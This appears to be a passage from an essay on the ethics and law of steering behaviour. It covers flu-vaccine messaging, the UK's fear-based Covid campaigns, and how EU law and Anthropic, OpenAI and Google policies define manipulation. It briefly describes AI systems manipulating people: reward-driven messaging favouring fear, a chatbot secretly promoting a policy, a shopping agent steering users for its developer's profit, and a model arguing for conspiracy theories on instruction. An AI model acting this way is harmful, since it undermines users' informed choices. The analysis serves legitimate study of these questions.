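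These results fit a distinction that matters for autonomy. People who already get flu shots mostly need help doing what they intend, which a reminder provides, while people who have decided against the shot need a reason to change their minds, which a one-line text can hardly supply. A system rewarded only for bookings would learn to ignore the second group, or to look for some pressure that works on them. ContagionLive (2026) reported a trial in which researchers instead sent some of the patients least likely to get vaccinated a text that let them choose from a list of barriers and concerns. The researchers were still trying to raise uptake, but they started by asking patients what was stopping them.

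A message that works in one place may also fail in another, so good results in the first don't necessarily justify using it in the second. In Denmark's NUDGE-FLU trial, which covered almost a million people aged 65 and over, a letter about the flu vaccine's benefits for the heart raised uptake by about 0.9 percentage points. A message about heart benefits made no detectable difference when the American health system Kaiser Permanente tried one.

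The Danish letters also didn't measurably improve people's health, but this is weaker evidence against them than it sounds, because a real benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose that vaccination halves a person's chance of going to hospital with flu, from 1% to 0.5%. If 100,000 letters lead to 900 extra vaccinations, they prevent four or five admissions out of roughly 600, while chance alone would change that total by about 25 from one winter to the next. The letters may have been worth their tiny cost, but the case for them depends on separate evidence that the vaccine works. Preventing five admissions per 100,000 people also can't justify much deceit or other questionable methods.

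### Frightening people during Covid-19

Britain's response to Covid-19 is a harder test of whether a good end justifies the means. An elected government was trying to save lives by steering people's behaviour, and the disputed method was fear, though no predictive model picked messages for individuals. On 22 March 2020, the day before Britain's first lockdown, a group of behavioural scientists who advised the government warned that many people did not feel personally threatened. They wrote that the complacent needed a stronger sense of threat, "using hard-hitting emotional messaging". They added that messages should also tell people how to reduce the danger, and that raising the sense of threat could have harmful side effects. The following January, the government ran advertisements that showed patients in oxygen masks and asked viewers if they could look the patients in the eyes and say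 they were helping by staying at home.

Critics, including the journalist Laura Dodsworth in her book *A State of Fear* (2021), accused the government of manipulating the public. Simon Ruda, a co-founder of the government's original "nudge unit", later called the level of fear the most serious mistake of the response. The psychologist Stephen Reicher, who belonged to the advisory group, replied that its advice had mostly been about trust and support, and that people had followed the rules out of a sense of common purpose. But some ministers did consider using fear. In December 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, proposed in a private message to "frighten the pants" off everyone with the new variant. The *Daily Telegraph* published the message in 2023.

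Frightening people isn't always manipulative. An 80-year-old in March 2020 had good reason to be afraid, and a message that alarmed her may have made her feelings fit the facts. A healthy 20-year-old had very little chance of dying, and her best reason to stay at home was that she might infect somebody else. A message that raised her sense of *personal* threat would have got her to do the right thing for a bad reason. On Noggle's and Renzo's accounts, that is manipulation if the sender knew the reason was bad. A picture of a patient in an oxygen mask is closer to the real reason, but it appeals to guilt, which someone who has followed the rules has no reason to feel.

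Personalisation could make this better or worse. A system could tell people of each age their actual risk and the risk they pose to others, which a single national slogan can't do. Or it could find the most frightening message for each person. If the system were rewarded only for compliance, the reward would not favour accurate messages over frightening ones. The pill-reminder program that Lauffenburger and colleagues tested at first favoured warnings about missed doses.

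The defence from good results also depends on how many lives the fear saved, which nobody knows. The government didn't randomly vary its advertising, and people were responding at the same time to new laws, news reports and the deaths themselves. Any harm from the fear is just as hard to isolate. Visits to emergency departments in England fell by more than half in April 2020 compared with a year earlier. Some of the people who stayed away needed treatment, but they may have been afraid of the virus, worried about burdening the hospitals, or both.

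There is also a political objection, because the government was frightening people partly to get them to follow its own rules, and frightened citizens are less likely to question those rules. Parliament and the press could still question them, and the advisers' papers became public, which is more scrutiny than most companies' experiments get. An election gives ministers authority to fight an epidemic, but it doesn't show that voters would accept every method, particularly one that makes them less likely to object.

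### What would divide the four positions

People who judge steering by welfare can approve of SAHELI on fairly weak evidence, because a call takes a few minutes of a woman's time and might do her a lot of good. They need stronger evidence to approve of frightening people, because fear is itself a harm. Defenders of autonomy can approve of SAHELI because a health worker talks to the woman and answers her questions, and this reason would hold even if the calcium result turned out to be chance. On the consent view, approval depends on the form she signed and her ability to leave, both of which need improvement. On the political view, it depends on who decided that listening should be the goal and that silent women should come last. The charity's staff and Google's developers worked this out together, apparently without involving any of the women.

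A disclosure experiment like the one needed for chatbots would show how far these views conflict in public health. A health service could tell a random half of its patients that a model chose their message and why. If both halves got vaccinated at the same rate, the service could satisfy the consent view and answer the complaint about hidden influence by telling everyone, without harming anyone's health. But if the explanation cut the gain in the vaccination rate from 2.0 percentage points to 1.5, telling a million patients would mean 5,000 fewer vaccinations. Someone who cares only about welfare would then not tell patients about the model, unless secrecy seemed likely to do more harm later by reducing trust. Someone who thinks patients must agree to the method would tell them anyway.

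The most useful trial of SAHELI would compare the system's choices with calling women in turn, measure health as well as listening, and include the women who never answer. If SAHELI's choices improved the average but left the women who never answer worse off than calling in turn would, supporters of the welfare view would disagree about whether that was a good result. Supporters of the political view would say that the women in the programme should help decide.

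## Where the law and AI companies draw the line

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with manipulation, but lawmakers still have to decide whether to forbid a method, such as deceiving people, or only the harm it causes. A rule against methods protects people who were tricked but not hurt, and a regulator can enforce it without measuring harm. But it needs a definition of manipulation, and the existing ones either include innocent behaviour or leave out obvious cases. A rule against harm is easier to define, but it permits any trick that leaves people no worse off. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulation only if it involves both a bad method and significant harm.

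### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), took effect in February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices* list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

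The usual example of a subliminal technique is an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. The guidelines also include influence when people don't know how it works or how it affects their decisions. Read literally, that covers the flu-shot message, because patients don't know that a prediction about them determined the wording. A court might prefer a narrower reading, because the Act's explanatory text, in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, describes subliminal stimuli as ones that people cannot perceive.

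Manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. The Act covers them even if the person notices them but can't resist, so manipulation need not be hidden. It also need not be intended by any human. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues for the point that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. However, a developer that took sensible precautions is not in breach if the manipulation is incidental.

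Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot that simply gets a fact wrong usually falls outside the ban if its developer has warned users about such errors and tried to limit them.

To distort behaviour materially, a technique must "appreciably" impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. To make an informed decision, she must know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting her. Two ideas in the guidelines come from consumer law. Accurate information can mislead through its presentation, and a regulator needs to prove only that the technique could change someone's behaviour, not that it did.

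Regulators normally ask how the average member of the targeted group would respond. This test works poorly for influence that changes the behaviour of one person in 256, because the average recipient does what she would have done anyway. A system that uses an uplift model also targets people who are easier to influence than average. The guidelines let regulators consider particular individuals when manipulation is personalised. Regulators could also treat the people the system selected as the targeted group.

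Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) pointed out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a draft of this ban covered changes in behaviour but not in preferences. A system could therefore escape the ban by changing what people want now, which could affect what they do years later. The final Act kept the focus on behaviour. The guidelines mention effects on opinions and beliefs, but the ban still applies only if a harmful decision follows. A feed that gradually gave its users a taste for outrage might never lead to a harmful decision that a regulator could identify.

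### Small harms to millions of people

The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. Whether a harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count as significant.

The guidelines apply this condition to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. They place it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. That reasoning is based on the smokers' welfare, and someone who cares about autonomy would want to know whether they had agreed to the techniques. In another example, a language course that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative, because its users know about them and have consented.

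Suppose a feed manipulates ten million people into staying up ten minutes longer one night. Together they lose about 1.7 million hours of sleep, but no one loses much. The guidelines are ambiguous about whether this could be significant harm. They tell regulators to consider the scale of a harm and its indirect effects on society, but they also say that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". The most natural reading is that scale can make a serious harm worse but can't make trivial harms significant. The guidelines also say the bans should be read narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

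A regulator would have two better arguments against the feed. The first is that the recital includes harms that accumulate over time, and ten minutes a night adds up to about 61 hours a year for each user. The second is that the feed could harm a few people badly. If it made one user in 100,000 seriously ill, 100 people would each suffer a significant harm. Proving that the feed caused their illnesses would be difficult, and the best evidence would probably come from the company's own experiments.

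Neither argument helps when the harm is political. If a company secretly swung 39,000 votes, it might change a government without making any particular voter ill or poor. Under the guidelines, broader harm to society may compound the listed kinds of harm, which suggests that societal harm isn't enough by itself.

### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator needn't show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines give the example of an algorithm that advertises predatory loans to people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. Another example would be an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture.

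The short list of vulnerabilities doesn't include loneliness, though exploiting loneliness may fall under the general ban on manipulation. The European Parliament's 2023 draft covered "known or predicted personality traits", and Franklin and colleagues wanted to extend this to traits such as suggestibility, but the final Act includes neither. A company that used a model to find the most trusting adults and aimed its arguments only at them would therefore not breach this article unless those adults also belonged to a listed group.

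An advertiser that targets people it suspects are depressed is a borderline case, because long-term depression may count as a disability but a bad week doesn't. The advertiser uses the same method and shows the same disrespect in both cases.

### The three cases under the AI Act

The flu-shot message is almost certainly legal under both articles, since its texts are true and a vaccination is good for most patients. It would probably remain so if no dose had been set aside. The text would then be deceptive, but getting a flu shot because of a lie is not a significant harm. (Other laws would still apply, including data protection law, which restricts the use of health records.)

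The feed could be illegal if it seriously harms some users. The guidelines say that addictive design can cause anxiety, depression and insomnia, but also that companies may legitimately pursue engagement if they respect users' autonomy and avoid significant harm. Whether a feed is illegal would therefore mostly be decided case by case. A regulator's strongest case would probably be against a feed that is addictive to children.

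The chatbot that secretly argues for a policy doesn't meet the guidelines' description of lawful persuasion, which includes explaining the system's objectives. But the ban probably doesn't cover this case, the most objectionable of the three, because coming to support basic income isn't a significant harm. The Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but this doesn't reveal that the AI has taken a side. The EU's separate law on political advertising may do more, because it requires disclosure and covers messages designed to influence legislation.

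Not every ban in the AI Act requires harm. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) doesn't require proof that the image hurt the person. Lawmakers may have been willing to ban this practice outright because it is much easier to define than manipulation.

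### Who enforces the ban

National regulators were originally responsible for enforcing the bans. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, an amendment adopted in July 2026 gave the European Commission sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large online platforms and for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office now oversees a large platform's feed, as well as a chatbot run by the company that made the underlying model. A national regulator would still oversee the health service, or a smaller company that rents somebody else's model.

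Member states and the Commission are still getting organised. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission their single contact point, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In October the Commission was still consulting on how companies under investigation could see the evidence against them. That month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the first test of the rules concerned incidents at AI laboratories, not manipulation. The ban on manipulation therefore seems to have been little used so far.

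### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free and informed decisions, whether or not significant harm results. A typical example of these "dark patterns" is a bright "accept" button with the option to refuse hidden three menus away. Because the article is about interfaces, it is less clear whether it covers the order of posts in a feed. It also does not apply to practices covered by consumer or data protection law.

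Article 27 deals with feeds directly, requiring platforms to explain the main factors that determine what their recommenders show. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

These rules reflect the consent view and share its weaknesses. Most users stay with the default, and a company can make the alternative hard to keep. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, ruling at first instance in a case brought by the campaign group Bits of Freedom, ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feed easy to reach and to stop undoing users' choices. Even an unprofiled feed can steer people, because a platform could satisfy Article 38 and still pursue engagement by showing everybody the posts that get the most clicks overall.

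Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to the political view. They require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to society, including risks to elections and public debate. A regulator can therefore act on a small effect across a whole population without finding an injured user. The platform makes the first assessment, but the Commission can disagree. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender broke the law by being addictive, and said that TikTok might have to change its basic design. Companies still choose the goals of their systems, although the Commission can tell them that a goal causes too much harm.

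### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would apply to businesses that deal with consumers, whether or not they run a platform. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty fairly specific duties. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that it would ban dark patterns such as false claims that a product is almost sold out, and that fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of global turnover. Users would also be able to turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

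The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is an average of about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Hardly anyone would call a €30 loss significant harm under the AI Act, so consumer law is a much better tool against small harms to many people.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal relies too much on users to protect themselves. She advises European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wants stronger protection. In the experiment on X's feed, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, which supports her concern about off switches. Users who turn off an addictive feature may still keep the habits it created.

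*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sees significant advances in the proposal but leaves open whether it would protect people well when prices are personalised or AI agents shop for them. An AI agent could make a dark pattern such as a countdown clock useless, because the clock wouldn't hurry it. The agent could also steer its user towards whichever shop pays its developer.

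### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Sunstein calls again for legal safeguards for choice engines in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and he has also argued for a right not to be manipulated. In his essay *Manipulation as Theft*, he says that people who disagree about ethics should be able to agree on this moral right. Followers of Kant hold that manipulation insults a person's dignity and takes away her agency. Those who care about welfare can object that a manipulator replaces her choice with his own, although she usually knows more about her own life than he does.

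He is more cautious about making this a legal right. A general ban would be vague and too broad, and the law doesn't forbid every lie either. He would start with particular practices that trick people out of their money, since he regards some manipulators as thieves. A hidden €5 fee would be an obvious target, even though the AI Act wouldn't cover so small a loss.

This is close to the approach of the Digital Fairness Act, and it seems sensible for shopping. But the chatbot that argues for a policy doesn't take anyone's money, so Sunstein's first legal bans would not help its users, though they could say that the company had violated their moral right not to be manipulated. The voter who has never used the chatbot couldn't say even that, because nobody manipulated her.

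### What AI companies forbid

Because European law leaves much persuasion unregulated, the rules that AI companies write for their models and customers matter a lot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid some kinds of manipulation, but they use different tests to decide which.

Anthropic's rule is closest to the autonomy view. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotions only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also in effect applies the publicity test to single conversations, since it says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it is influencing her, or expects her to be upset if she found out.

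Businesses that build on Claude may rename it, limit it to certain subjects and adjust its usual balance on contested questions. They may not have it manipulate users against the users' own interests, for example with false urgency or threats. This rule depends on what counts as harm to users, so a company that sincerely believed in basic income could argue that a secret instruction to promote it harmed no one. The secrecy is a clearer warning sign, since the company hides the instruction because users would mind.

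OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda "of its own". In the versions published in 2025, steering includes concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising viewpoints, so the rule covers one-sided arguments even if every statement in them is true. The phrase "of its own" doesn't by itself settle what should happen when the agenda belongs to a business using the model. OpenAI's usage policies from October 2025 are clearer on this, because they forbid customers from manipulating or deceiving people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and rule out political campaigning and lobbying. A customer could hardly run the basic income chatbot under those terms, even with a notice.

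The Model Spec lets people ask for persuasive political writing aimed at a general audience, but not for content meant to manipulate the views of particular individuals or groups. This limit addresses the fear of personalised propaganda, though in experiments so far, general messages have often worked about as well as tailored ones.

Google's rules focus more on deception and harm. Its prohibited-use policy for generative AI, dated December 2024, forbids scams, deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes, but has no general rule against one-sided persuasion. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for safeguards if a model becomes so good at manipulation that someone could use it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. This threshold accounts for effects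 on whole populations, which the AI Act mostly doesn't, but it is far too high to cover a shopping assistant or a mildly slanted chatbot. DeepMind's own researchers apply a stricter standard in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, which treats manipulation as a harm in itself even when it fails.

A company's written rules also don't guarantee how its model behaves. Anthropic had already published its constitution when it released Claude Opus 4.6, but the model still argued effectively for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to. Outsiders therefore need to test models as well as read the rules.

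### Who may set the goal

The laws and company policies contain many rules about how a steerer may influence people and how much harm it may do, but very few about who may choose a goal for a population. A platform can comply with the Digital Services Act and still optimise a country's feeds for engagement or harmony without having to consult the people who live there.

Anthropic's constitution comes closest to addressing this question. It tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and to consider whether the power comes from a fair process, is subject to real checks and operates openly. Lazar makes much the same demands. But the passage is about serious abuses such as election fraud and coups, and would hardly cover a company choosing a new goal for its feed.

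AI companies also write these rules themselves and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks under its main safety framework, saying its other policies would deal with the risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Either company may have been right, but the people whose beliefs AI could influence had no say in either decision.
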